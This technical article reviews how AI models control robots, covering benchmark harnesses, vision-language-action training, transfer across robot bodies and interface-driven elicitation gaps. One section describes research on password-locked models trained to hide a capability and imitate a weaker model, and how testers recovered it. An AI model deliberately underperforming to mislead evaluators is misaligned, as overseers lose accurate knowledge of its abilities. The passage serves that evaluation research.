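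OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on games outside the public set. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between actions and uses compaction.

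| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, presumably because the model had to work out much of the game again at each move. A rule discovered on the first level of a game still holds on later levels, which build on it. An attempt to put a plate on a stove with the robot arm has no later levels, and the models may have learned little during it that was worth keeping. This could explain why deleting most of the history did little harm with the robot arm.

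The latest results also depend on the harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports lower scores with the Standard harness, the highest being 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. Smaller models score far lower. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, although it scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where a model infers a rule from worked examples and doesn't have to act. Finding a rule by experiment is evidently a separate skill, though the quadratic penalty makes the difference look larger.

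The stronger models' notes show how they learn. In one game, GPT-6 Astra mapped commands to their effects as it discovered them, noting which point on the grid rotated a mechanism and which ones lengthened or shortened its parts. In a harness that let it run code, the model wrote a program to navigate a maze, extended it when it met guards and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

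Other teams have built harnesses around this method. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. That score is somewhat inflated because the team replayed games that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) uses a much smaller open-weight model that tries short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. The model scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

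These general methods work far better than instructions written for one game. At the launch, The Decoder reported that a hand-made harness had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew, but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

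The score counts actions but not the time between them, so a model can think for a minute before each move without lowering its score. The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A model that has found the button for "rotate" doesn't have to measure its effect again. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the test in spring 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so the model that failed to bring the beach ball home was also very poor at learning unexplained controls. Its successors are much better at this, but they would still have to control a ball that responds differently to every push and keeps rolling while they think.

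## Training models to act and moving skills between robots

For many robots, a general model would take too long to work out the controls by trial and error, so developers usually train a model beforehand on recordings of robots at work. The resulting vision-language-action model (VLA) can send commands fast enough for smooth movement. However, it learns the skill as performed by a particular body, so much of the training can fail to carry over to a different gripper, arm or camera position.

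### How a VLM becomes a VLA

Training starts with demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control while the system records the camera images, the joint positions and every command. Developers then cut the recordings into examples that each pair an instruction and the robot's observations with the sequence of commands that came next, called an action chunk. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that predicts chunks of 50 commands. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a newer chunk.

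A VLM produces text as tokens, so the simplest way to get actions from it is to turn actions into tokens too. Developers divide the range of each movement into bins, often 256 of them, and assign each bin to a token that the VLM rarely uses. If a gripper moves at most 1 cm up or down per command, each of 256 bins is about 0.08 mm wide. If bin 0 is the largest upward move, a downward move of 0.6 cm falls in bin 204.

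The model now learns actions the way it learned text. It gives every possible token a probability, and the loss for each example is

loss = −ln p(demonstrated token)

If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. When training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. The formula doesn't measure whether the robot completes the task, because the model is only learning to imitate. It also penalises all wrong tokens equally, even though bin 203 is off by a fraction of a millimetre and bin 20 by more than a centimetre.

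The alternative is to add an action head, a smaller network that reads the VLM's internal activations and produces continuous numbers. Developers often train it by flow matching, which teaches it to turn random noise into an action. For each demonstrated action *a*, the training program draws a random value *r* and mixes the two:

x = (1 − t) r + t a

Here *t* is a random number between 0 and 1. The head takes *x* and *t* as input and is trained to predict *a* − *r*, the velocity that leads from the noise to the action. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. For example, if the demonstrated move is 4 cm, the noise is −1 cm and *t* is 0.2, then *x* is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0 and the correct velocity is 5. Following that velocity for the remaining 0.8 gives 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 cm, the demonstrated move. When controlling a robot, the head starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps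 along the velocities it predicts (five steps in π0.7).

Flow matching helps a model avoid averaging different demonstrations of the same task. Suppose half the demonstrators steered the gripper 5 cm to the left of a cup and half 5 cm to the right. A network trained to predict the path directly, with a squared error, would learn the average and steer the gripper into the cup. A flow-matching head can produce either path, depending on the noise it starts from.

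Many recent VLAs use both methods. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) adds the two losses together, so that the VLM learns to predict tokens and the head learns to produce movements. It also stops the head's errors from changing the VLM's weights, because the head starts with random weights and its early errors could spoil what the VLM has already learned. π0.7, which combines a VLM of 4 billion parameters with a head of 860 million, has the same safeguard.

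### Why one token can mean two motions

Suppose developers scale the 256 bins to each robot's own demonstrations. Token 204 then means 0.6 cm down on the robot described above, but 1.8 cm down on a second robot that moves up to 3 cm per command. If both grippers start 6 cm above a table, ten such commands bring the first to the surface but direct the second to a point 12 cm below it.

A single scale for all robots removes this difference but leaves others. Ai and colleagues' UR5e arms receive 20 commands a second, while their other robots receive 50. If a token moves the gripper 0.6 cm per command, repeating it for one second moves a UR5e's gripper 12 cm and another robot's 30 cm. Joint angles have a similar problem, because turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) moves the gripper 5 cm if the arm reaches 50 cm, but 9 cm if it reaches 90 cm.

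Developers can avoid the joint problem by describing every action as a movement of the gripper and using inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles. Zha and colleagues point out that some VLAs already do this and still hardly work on new robots. Ai and colleagues saw no noticeable benefit from gripper commands over joint commands when they moved tasks between robots with earlier models. Common units evidently don't solve the whole problem. The model has also learned what the gripper it trained with looks like, where the cameras sit and how far the arm can reach.

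### From RT-2 to pooled robot data

Google DeepMind's RT-2 established the VLA approach in 2023. The model represented actions as tokens and was trained on web data and robot demonstrations together. Google DeepMind tested whether its knowledge from the web carried over to instructions that weren't in the robot data. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, an instruction to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. RT-2 had learned her face from the web data and the movement from the robot data. A VLA like RT-2 can't untie a shoelace if no demonstration contains that movement. The tests used the type of robot RT-2 had been trained on, so they measured the transfer of knowledge about objects and words, not transfer between bodies.

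Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration of many laboratories published in 2023 and 2024, pooled demonstrations from different robots. A model trained on the pool often controlled a laboratory's robot better than a model trained on that laboratory's data alone. Again, the robots in the tests were also in the training data.

Later models were trained on this pool and on larger collections, but Zha and colleagues found that several still depended on the particular robot. They tested five publicly released VLAs on the standard DROID arm, which many laboratories use and which appears in common training data. Only π0.5-DROID, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 with extra training on that arm, achieved a meaningful success rate. On three robots new to the models, all five scored zero. Zha and colleagues note that Open X-Embodiment covers only a few dozen types of robot because each new type requires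 buying a machine and recording people operating it, which costs much more than adding new rooms or objects.

### What robot training can damage

Robot recordings contain little language and few of the subjects that a VLM learned about from the web. Training a VLM on them can therefore overwrite its older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking VLAs and the VLMs they were built from the same questions about images. The VLAs included OpenVLA, a well-known open model built from a VLM called Prismatic, and their own VLM2VLA, built from Google's Gemma 3.

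| Test | Prismatic | OpenVLA | Gemma 3 12B | VLM2VLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University-level questions (MMMU) | 35.0 | 26.3 | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| Questions that require the image (MMStar) | 38.8 | 0 | 46.3 | 48.0 |
| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | 42.5 | 0 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 54.6 | 0 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| General questions in English (MMBench) | 66.2 | 0 | 76.9 | 68.5 |
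| The same questions in Chinese | 55.7 | 43.0 | 74.7 | 67.6 |

Lost understanding alone doesn't explain OpenVLA's scores of zero. MMStar is multiple choice, so guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right. A score of zero suggests the model no longer gave answers in a usable form. The last two rows also suggest this, since OpenVLA scored zero in English but 43.0 in Chinese on the same questions. The training clearly damaged its ability to answer questions, but some of its knowledge may have survived.

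VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of its original score on each of these tests. Hancock and colleagues first used Gemini to rewrite the robot demonstrations as text. Each example contained a subtask, a rough direction such as "move left", and distances written as ordinary numbers. They then trained Gemma with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to them.

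To separate the effects of the two changes, they also trained a version that used LoRA but coded actions as rarely used tokens. This version kept about as much of its knowledge as VLM2VLA did, so LoRA was the main reason it didn't forget. Expressing actions in language made more difference to how the robot used that knowledge. One task was to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who doesn't appear in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the token version in 30%. OpenVLA did best at picking up a carrot, a task in its training data, probably because it had trained on many more demonstrations.

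VLM2VLA took a median of 6.1 seconds to produce each set of actions, which is too slow for most robots. It could move the gripper but not rotate it, and it relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect when a subtask was complete.

Other repairs also have drawbacks. The most common is co-training, which mixes questions about images and text into the robot data. In Hancock and colleagues' tests, it worked fairly well for the open model MolmoAct, which scored 57.5 at reading text in photographs, but poorly for π0.5, which scored 10.0. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) notes that developers can also freeze the VLM and train only an action module, but the VLM then can't adapt fully to robot control. It proposes merging the parameters of already trained models, which requires no further training.

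A VLA can do well at familiar work after losing most of its ability to answer questions. π0.5 scored badly on Hancock and colleagues' tests, yet Zha and colleagues considered it the strongest VLA base model available to the public. The lost knowledge matters when an instruction depends on it, as with Ash Ketchum. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) examines a different kind of forgetting, and concludes that VLAs learning one robot task after another retain the earlier tasks well.

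### When the picture outweighs the instruction

VLAs also learn to ignore instructions. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, each arrangement of objects usually comes with only one task, so a model can learn to put the bowl on the plate whenever it sees a certain arrangement, whatever the instruction.

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) kept the tabletop scenes the same and changed the instructions. It tested π0.5 on 40 original LIBERO tasks and 59 new ones, with 20 attempts at each. The model succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% of attempts at the new ones.

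| What the new instruction changed | Tasks | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| The place to put it | 13 | 0% |
| The description that tells two similar objects apart | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 never once put an object in the new place, in 260 attempts. The same arm can reach those places, so the body is not at fault. This is the weakness that let CaP-Agent0 beat π0.5 on changed instructions in *CaP-X*. Ye and colleagues saw something similar on real robots, where VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

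Hou and Zhao tried to fix this with about 150 demonstrations for each of several new tasks. Training on a single new task raised success from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. Training on one original task and five new ones raised success at the new ones from 0% to 28%, but success was only 4% when they included all 40 original tasks. When they trained on 16 new tasks from a wider range of scenes and no original ones, success fell from 26.2% to 6.2%.

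They conclude that current VLAs have a fundamental difficulty with varied instructions, but their experiments are too small to show that. They used LoRA on one consumer graphics card, with eight examples per training step, and the model might have learned all 16 tasks in a larger run. Results for π0.7 also suggest that the weakness is not permanent. In one test, Ai and colleagues told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although its training data only showed the opposite. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, but only when it also received a subgoal image, which shows how the scene should look a few seconds later. A second model with 14 billion parameters generates these images from the instruction, so the VLA receives its target as an image, the form of input it attends to most.

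### Four things called transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" when they move a skill to another robot, but they change different things. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) makes the same point about "zero-shot", which depends on what developers kept out of the training data. One model it discusses worked in new rooms without any data from them, but on a type of robot it had already trained on. At least four changes go by the name of transfer:

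- **A new gripper.** The arm moves as before, but the gripper looks different to the camera on the robot's wrist, and its fingertips may be in a different place.
- **A new arm.** The joints, reach and weight change, although the robot may still pick things up between two jaws.
- **A new body plan.** The number or arrangement of limbs changes, so the old way of doing the task may be impossible.
- **Human video to robot.** The recordings show what should happen to the objects but contain no robot commands.

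### New grippers and new arms

Zha and colleagues' LAP also represents actions as language but avoids VLM2VLA's slowness. A simple program turns each recorded chunk of actions into a sentence such as "move forward 3 cm, tilt left 10 degrees", so no second model is needed to label the data. The VLM learns to predict these sentences, and a flow-matching head learns the exact movements. When LAP controls a robot, only the head produces actions, 25 times a second. Half the sentences give directions relative to the robot's base and half relative to its gripper, and the prompt gives the reference frame.

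The team tested the 3-billion-parameter version of LAP on three robots absent from its training data. One was a familiar type of Franka arm with a new gripper and wrist camera. The other two were a six-joint YAM arm and a seven-joint Kinova arm. Each robot had two tasks, such as sorting objects into a basket or pulling a tissue from a box, with 20 attempts at each. LAP succeeded in 52% of attempts.

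That is about twice the success rate of the best alternative, a copy of π0.5 that the team trained on the same data. The two models differed only in how the VLM's actions were coded, so this is good evidence for writing them as language. The publicly released VLAs scored zero, but that comparison is less informative. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) got far better results from π0.5 on a new robot by converting its commands. Their code calculates where the commands would put the fingertips of the original gripper, then finds the joint angles that put the new robot's fingertips in the same place. With this conversion, π0.5 earned 69.5% of the available credit on a YAM arm.

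π0.5's score of 69.5% shows that it retained much of its skill on an arm where Zha and colleagues had recorded a complete failure, though the two studies used different tasks. Piseno and colleagues gave partial credit, so the score does not mean that π0.5 completed most tasks. Much of the failure that Zha and colleagues recorded must have come from the mapping of commands to effects, which ordinary geometry can supply.

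Piseno and colleagues then addressed what the model sees. The gripper fills a large part of the wrist camera's image, and a VLA trained on one gripper comes to expect it there. Their method works as follows:

1. A program uses the robot's design files and joint angles to calculate which pixels the gripper covers.
2. The image encoder divides the picture into 256 patches and ignores those that the gripper mostly covers.
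3. During training, the program randomly alters the outline of the covered area, so that the model doesn't learn the shape of one particular gripper.
4. On a new robot, the program covers the new gripper in the same way and converts the commands as before.

They trained π0.5 this way on DROID, about 350 hours of recordings from one type of arm and gripper. The table shows the average credit over 48 attempts per robot and method, with standard errors of about 3 to 5 points.

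| Robot | π0.5 with converted commands | LAP | Cloak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original arm and gripper (no conversion needed) | 89.3% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| Same arm, new gripper | 69.0% | 60.9% | 85.1% |
| YAM arm and gripper | 69.5% | 68.5% | 86.3% |
| Same arm, five-fingered hand | 54.4% | 60.2% | 81.8% |

Hiding the gripper did not measurably reduce performance on the original robot and preserved most of the skill on the others. Removing the wrist camera instead cut π0.5's score on the original robot from 89.3% to 36.5%. The random changes to the outline helped most with the five-fingered hand, where a version without them scored 65.1%.

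Switching to the hand is a smaller change than it sounds because the conversion uses the tips of the thumb and middle finger as two jaws, and the team designed a camera mount that puts the fingers where the old gripper would appear in the image. Piseno and colleagues don't claim that the model learned to use a hand. Their result is evidence that the model can transfer to new grippers and to a new arm with a gripper, for tasks that two fingertips can do.

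LAP performed about as well as π0.5 in this comparison, which weakens the case that language is the key to transfer. Piseno and colleagues suggest that LAP's original test robots all had grippers of the same type and colour, so the wrist camera's view hardly changed. However, LAP has the advantage of not needing the extra fingertip conversion.

A model can lose little performance on a new arm when little else changes. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (October 2026) trained a VLM on recordings from a six-joint UR3 arm, then replaced the arm with a seven-joint Flexiv in the same scenes. Average success was 63.9% on the UR3 and 62.2% on the Flexiv. The model outputs gripper positions, and inverse kinematics computes the joint angles, so changing the arm left the model's task mostly the same.

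### A familiar robot with an unfamiliar task

π0.7's best-known transfer result concerns laundry. Physical Intelligence recorded people folding shirts mostly with a pair of light arms, then asked π0.7 to fold them with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. It had no recordings of those arms folding any laundry. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts.

The training data showed the UR5e doing other jobs, such as putting a bag in a backpack, so only the pairing of that robot with that task was new to the model. Both set-ups have two arms with two-jawed grippers, but the UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. On the light arms, people usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. It was therefore doing more than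 replaying recorded movements on different joints.

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with ten of their most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice steering robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. The operators succeeded on 80.6% of their first attempts. On average, they earned 90.9% of the available credit for progress through the task, slightly more than π0.7's 85.6%. This shows that π0.7 can match skilled people at steering an awkward machine for the first time. The comparison doesn't measure how either would do against a person folding by hand.

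### New body plans

π0.7 also gives a modest example of a skill moving to a different arrangement of limbs. To put a shirt in a bag, the smaller robot holds the bag open with one arm and inserts the shirt with the other. A taller UR5e robot had only one arm, so it couldn't copy this. π0.7 used a single-arm pick-and-place movement instead, and clearly outperformed π0.5 and its successor π0.6.

*OmniAct* (Krishna, November 2026) addresses the shortage of robot types by generating one million robot designs in simulation. The model receives a graph showing where each robot's joints are, which way they turn and how they connect, and it predicts a movement for every joint. OmniAct succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 episodes with robots and scenes it had not trained on, compared with 17.8% for π0.5.

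The strongest baseline scored 57.9%, so OmniAct's lead over it is much smaller than its lead over π0.5. On the types of task that GPT-6 Astra also attempted, OmniAct scored 64.7% and GPT-6 Astra 41.1%, but OmniAct had trained on simulated manipulation, while GPT-6 Astra is a general model. On a physical robot that it hadn't trained on, OmniAct succeeded nearly twice as often as the next-best method. One physical robot is a small sample, but the simulated test covers far more variety than three or four machines in a laboratory can.

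Results with a humanoid have so far relied on extra training or left out the VLA. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) trained the VLAct model on single and paired arms, then fine-tuned it on a simulated GR-1 humanoid. It reports that the earlier training gave VLAct a better start on the new body. This is evidence of faster learning on a new body plan, but not of zero-shot control. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) let a general model call ready-made humanoid skills instead of training a VLA.

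Companies have begun to sell the transfer of skills between robots. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), published in October, advertises a model, priced from $3 an hour, that can control unfamiliar robots without fine-tuning or demonstrations. The offer covers robots with two arms and two-jawed grippers. The arms can differ a good deal, but the body plan stays the same.

### Learning from video of people and other robots

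Video is far more plentiful than robot recordings, but it doesn't contain the commands that a VLA needs to imitate. Ye and colleagues get round this with a world action model, which starts from a video generator instead of a VLM. Their model, DreamZero, predicts the next stretch of video and the robot's actions together. In effect it splits the problem in two:

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | past, video)

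The first factor describes how the scene should change, and the second gives the commands that would produce that change. Video without commands can improve the first factor, but the second still requires recordings from the robot itself.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings from the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms. They then chose nine tasks absent from this data and filmed demonstrations of each, eight with a pair of YAM arms and eight with people. They gave the model the video but no commands, and tested it on the AgiBot.

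| Extra video | Length | Average progress on the new tasks | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 38.3% | 7.6 |
| Another robot | 20 minutes | 55.4% | 9.5 |
| People | 12 minutes | 54.3% | 10.4 |

This result supports the idea that a robot can learn about a new task by watching another body do it. It does not show control of an unseen body, because DreamZero had trained on the robot used in the test. Videos of the YAM and of human hands helped about equally, even though the YAM and the AgiBot both have two arms with two-jawed grippers, while human hands look and move quite differently.

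The evidence for either gain is fairly weak. If the errors are independent, the 17-point gain from robot video has a standard error of about 12 points, so chance could plausibly explain it. The models trained on the new video also had 10,000 extra training steps, and no model in the comparison had the extra steps without the video.

Ye and colleagues also adapted DreamZero to the YAM arms, this time training it on commands as well as video. After 55 demonstrations totaling about 30 minutes, it could follow instructions involving objects absent from those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The similar grippers presumably helped it transfer to the new arms with so little data.

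*Zero-WAM* (August 2026) takes a video of a person doing the task as its instruction before it controls the robot. On seven simulated tasks that were missing from its robot training, it succeeded in 46.95% of attempts, while two other models that predict video and actions scored 17.45% and 10.98%. Only Zero-WAM ever stacked three blocks. Its developers credit the improvement to the combination of human video and robot training that they had balanced across tasks.

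## How much ability the wrong interface hides

Like training on robot data, a better interface can raise a model's score a great deal, but it does so without changing the model. The cursor that raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate at kitchen tasks from 6% to 32% was an early example, and later interfaces have made much larger differences.

### A difference between two scores

Let *S*(*m*, *i*) be the share of tasks that model *m* completes through interface *i*, counting the prompts and software around the model as part of the interface. The elicitation gap is then a difference between two scores of the same model:

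gap = S(m, better interface) − S(m, test interface)

A test uses one interface out of many, so its score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A success proves that the model can do the task with the help it had, but a failure may be caused by the interface. If a better interface raises the score, the increase is a lower bound on how much ability the first interface hid, because the better interface is unlikely to be the best possible one. Both bounds apply to success rates over many attempts, since luck can push the score from a few attempts above the true rate.

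For a fair comparison, the better interface must not supply the ability being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests where to draw the line for language models. A model *exhibits* a capability if it performs well on representative inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A reasonable prompt does not itself supply the capability, so it can ask a model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. With a robot, a tool that reports the coordinates of a chosen point mostly provides a measurement, whereas a ready-made function for putting a bowl on a plate would do the whole task. Many interfaces fall in between, so part of the performance gap between two interfaces may reflect help with the task itself.

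This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every prompt. Evaluators therefore put a lot of work into elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, such as giving the model a command line, choosing the best of several answers, or having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The protocol's checklist includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing egregious failures and checking that the model is using its tools properly. METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, included elicitation guidelines in an example test protocol and suggested that they could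 help with any evaluation of a model's capabilities.

More elaborate software doesn't always reveal more ability. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell with METR's own default harnesses, and found that the companies' agents gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 no advantage. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Developers train their models heavily on code and terminals, so perhaps any competent coding harness is familiar enough, but a robot arm is much less familiar.

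### Models with a known hidden ability

Testers rarely know the most that a model can do, so they can't tell whether their methods have brought out its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide an ability. Each model learned to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the coding test, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The team then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the resulting score with the model's score when given the password.

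On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Without good demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked, as long as the testers could recognise a good answer and the model's first attempts weren't too poor. A similar later study, *The Elicitation Game*, also found fine-tuning the most effective method. Putting a few examples in the prompt worked fairly well, but steering the model's internal activations did not.

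If a model's programming score jumps after one demonstration, the model must already have had the ability, because one demonstration contains far too little information to teach programming. Similarly, if a robot interface contains no knowledge of bowls or drawers but raises the score on tasks involving them, that knowledge must already have been in the model. However, the best score a password-locked model can reach is known, while nobody knows the best score a general model could reach with a robot arm.

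### Rehearsing a movement before making it

Hu and colleagues designed VIA (short for Visual Interface Agent) to resemble 3D design software. They connected it to two unmodified coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had them control a simulated arm. The screen shows two camera feeds and a cloud of coloured points, reconstructed from depth cameras, which the agent can view from different angles. It also shows a blue virtual gripper. To pick up a bowl, an agent might go through these steps:

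1. It takes a screenshot and points at the bowl's rim. The interface marks the spot with a crosshair and returns its coordinates in metres.
2. It clicks on the rim. The virtual gripper jumps to a position 7 cm short of that point, measured along the direction in which its fingers face.
3. It shifts or turns the virtual gripper and receives a new picture after every change. The real gripper stays still, and the agent can undo everything.
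4. When the preview looks right, it submits the virtual gripper's position and orientation as a waypoint.
5. A simple controller moves the real gripper to the waypoint in a straight line.
6. It looks at the result and sets the next waypoint. Closing the gripper takes a waypoint of its own.

The third step adds a feedback loop inside the usual one, so the agent can correct a misjudged position before the arm touches anything. Without the preview, an agent could make the same corrections with the real gripper, but a miss of a few centimetres may knock the bowl away and change the task.

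Hu and colleagues tested each model on six tasks, with ten starting arrangements per task. They also ran most of the models without the interface. These agents saw the same images and used the same controller, but they had to state a target position and orientation, and the arm moved there at once.

| Model | Successes without the interface | Successes with VIA | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
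| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4 of 60 (7%) | 23 of 60 (38%) | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not tested | 26 of 60 (43%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 60 (7%) | 39 of 60 (65%) | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 of 60 (25%) | 44 of 60 (73%) | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 of 60 (93%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 7 |

Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 usually failed without the interface and usually succeeded with it, but the benefit varied a lot between tasks. Sol turned on a stove once in ten attempts without the interface and every time with it, but its successes at fitting a square nut over a peg rose only from two to three. Fable 5 went from two successes to ten at putting a bowl on a plate, and from one to four at building the less forgiving T-shape.

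It is unclear which part of VIA helped. Hu and colleagues consider the preview its core, but the agents without the interface also lacked the movable camera, the commands for small relative shifts and the tool that returns a point's coordinates. That tool could account for much of the gain, since it does much the same job as the cursor that helped Claude Mythos Preview. Testing a version with the coordinate tool but no preview would show whether the gain depends on the preview.

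GPT-6 Astra hardly needed the VIA interface. All four of its failures came without VIA, but that split would happen by chance about 6% of the time if VIA made no difference. Its perfect score with VIA also leaves no room to measure a larger benefit, so harder tasks might still show a wide gap. Astra averaged 51 tool calls per successful episode, against 90 for Sol, and each success cost about $3 in computing fees.

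Written instructions mattered less than the interface. Hu and colleagues wrote out how they would do five of the tasks and included lists of example waypoints. With these instructions, Opus 4.8 went from 31 successes in 50 attempts to 38, and Sol went from 34 to 37. Sol got slightly worse at opening the middle drawer because it sometimes opened the wrong drawer.

The team then used GPT-6 Astra and VIA to control a Stretch 4, a commercial wheeled robot with one arm, from random starting positions in a room. The robot's depth readings were too sparse for a point cloud, so the virtual gripper appeared on ordinary camera images. The system succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at five tasks, including folding a towel, opening a basket and moving a toy lion from a shelf to a drawer that was out of view. In the one failure, the gripper grabbed a lamp's stem instead of its pull chain, which was the same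 silver colour. While wiping a mark off a table, the model moved the gripper aside to check the surface, and in one episode it switched to pushing the wipe with a closed gripper because holding it hadn't worked. The team didn't test the robot without the interface. Given Astra's results in simulation, it might have done nearly as well without it.

### Why these scores are so much higher than earlier ones

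In the direct-control tests that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, no model succeeded with the arm in more than 5.5% of attempts. Almost everything differed between those tests and the study in which VIA reached 100%, so we can't credit the gap to either the interface or the progress of models.

| | Earlier direct control | VIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
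| Tasks | 40 kitchen tasks | Six tabletop tasks |
| Commands | Gripper motions that take effect at once | Waypoints, previewed with a virtual gripper |
| Controller | Carries out each motion as the model sends it | Moves the gripper in a straight line to each waypoint |

The comparisons within Hu and colleagues' study are more useful. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7% of attempts without the interface, much like the models in the earlier tests, and adding the interface alone raised that to 65%. But Astra reached 93% without it, so a better model can also produce most of the rise.

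How much the VIA interface helps depends on the model using it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25% without VIA and 73% with it, while Astra scored 93% without it and 100% with it. VIA therefore added 48 points for Sol but only 7 for Astra. Even within one study, no single figure can express how much of the 75-point improvement from Sol alone to Astra with VIA is due to the interface.

Results also depend on the choice of tasks. Astra scored 93% on Hu and colleagues' six tasks but succeeded in less than half of its EBench episodes when it chose the gripper positions itself, so the 93% does not show that direct control of robot arms is solved.

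### Exact positions and repeated attempts

Some interfaces don't require the model to see. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) describes FAEA, in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes a Python script to control a simulated robot. The script can read the true position of every object from the simulator. If the script fails, the model examines what happened, rewrites the script and tries again, until one succeeds or the model stops trying. FAEA solved about 85% of 120 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, 86% of 70 trials from ManiSkill3 and 96% of 50 tasks from MetaWorld.

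In one LIBERO task, the robot failed to lift a bowl. The coordinates showed that the bowl had moved nearly 5 cm before the gripper closed, and the model inferred that the gripper was pushing it away. The model then wrote a script that lowered the gripper from directly above. With a camera, it might have missed such a small movement.

Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that these scores can't be compared directly with those of systems that use cameras. Repeated attempts also raise the scores. With up to ten attempts per task, FAEA solved about 71% of the LIBERO tasks, and without that limit it solved 17 of the 35 it had failed. The hard ManiSkill3 tasks averaged about 26 attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 26 attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. Repeated failures are acceptable when practicing in a simulator, but a real robot might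 break something on the first attempt.

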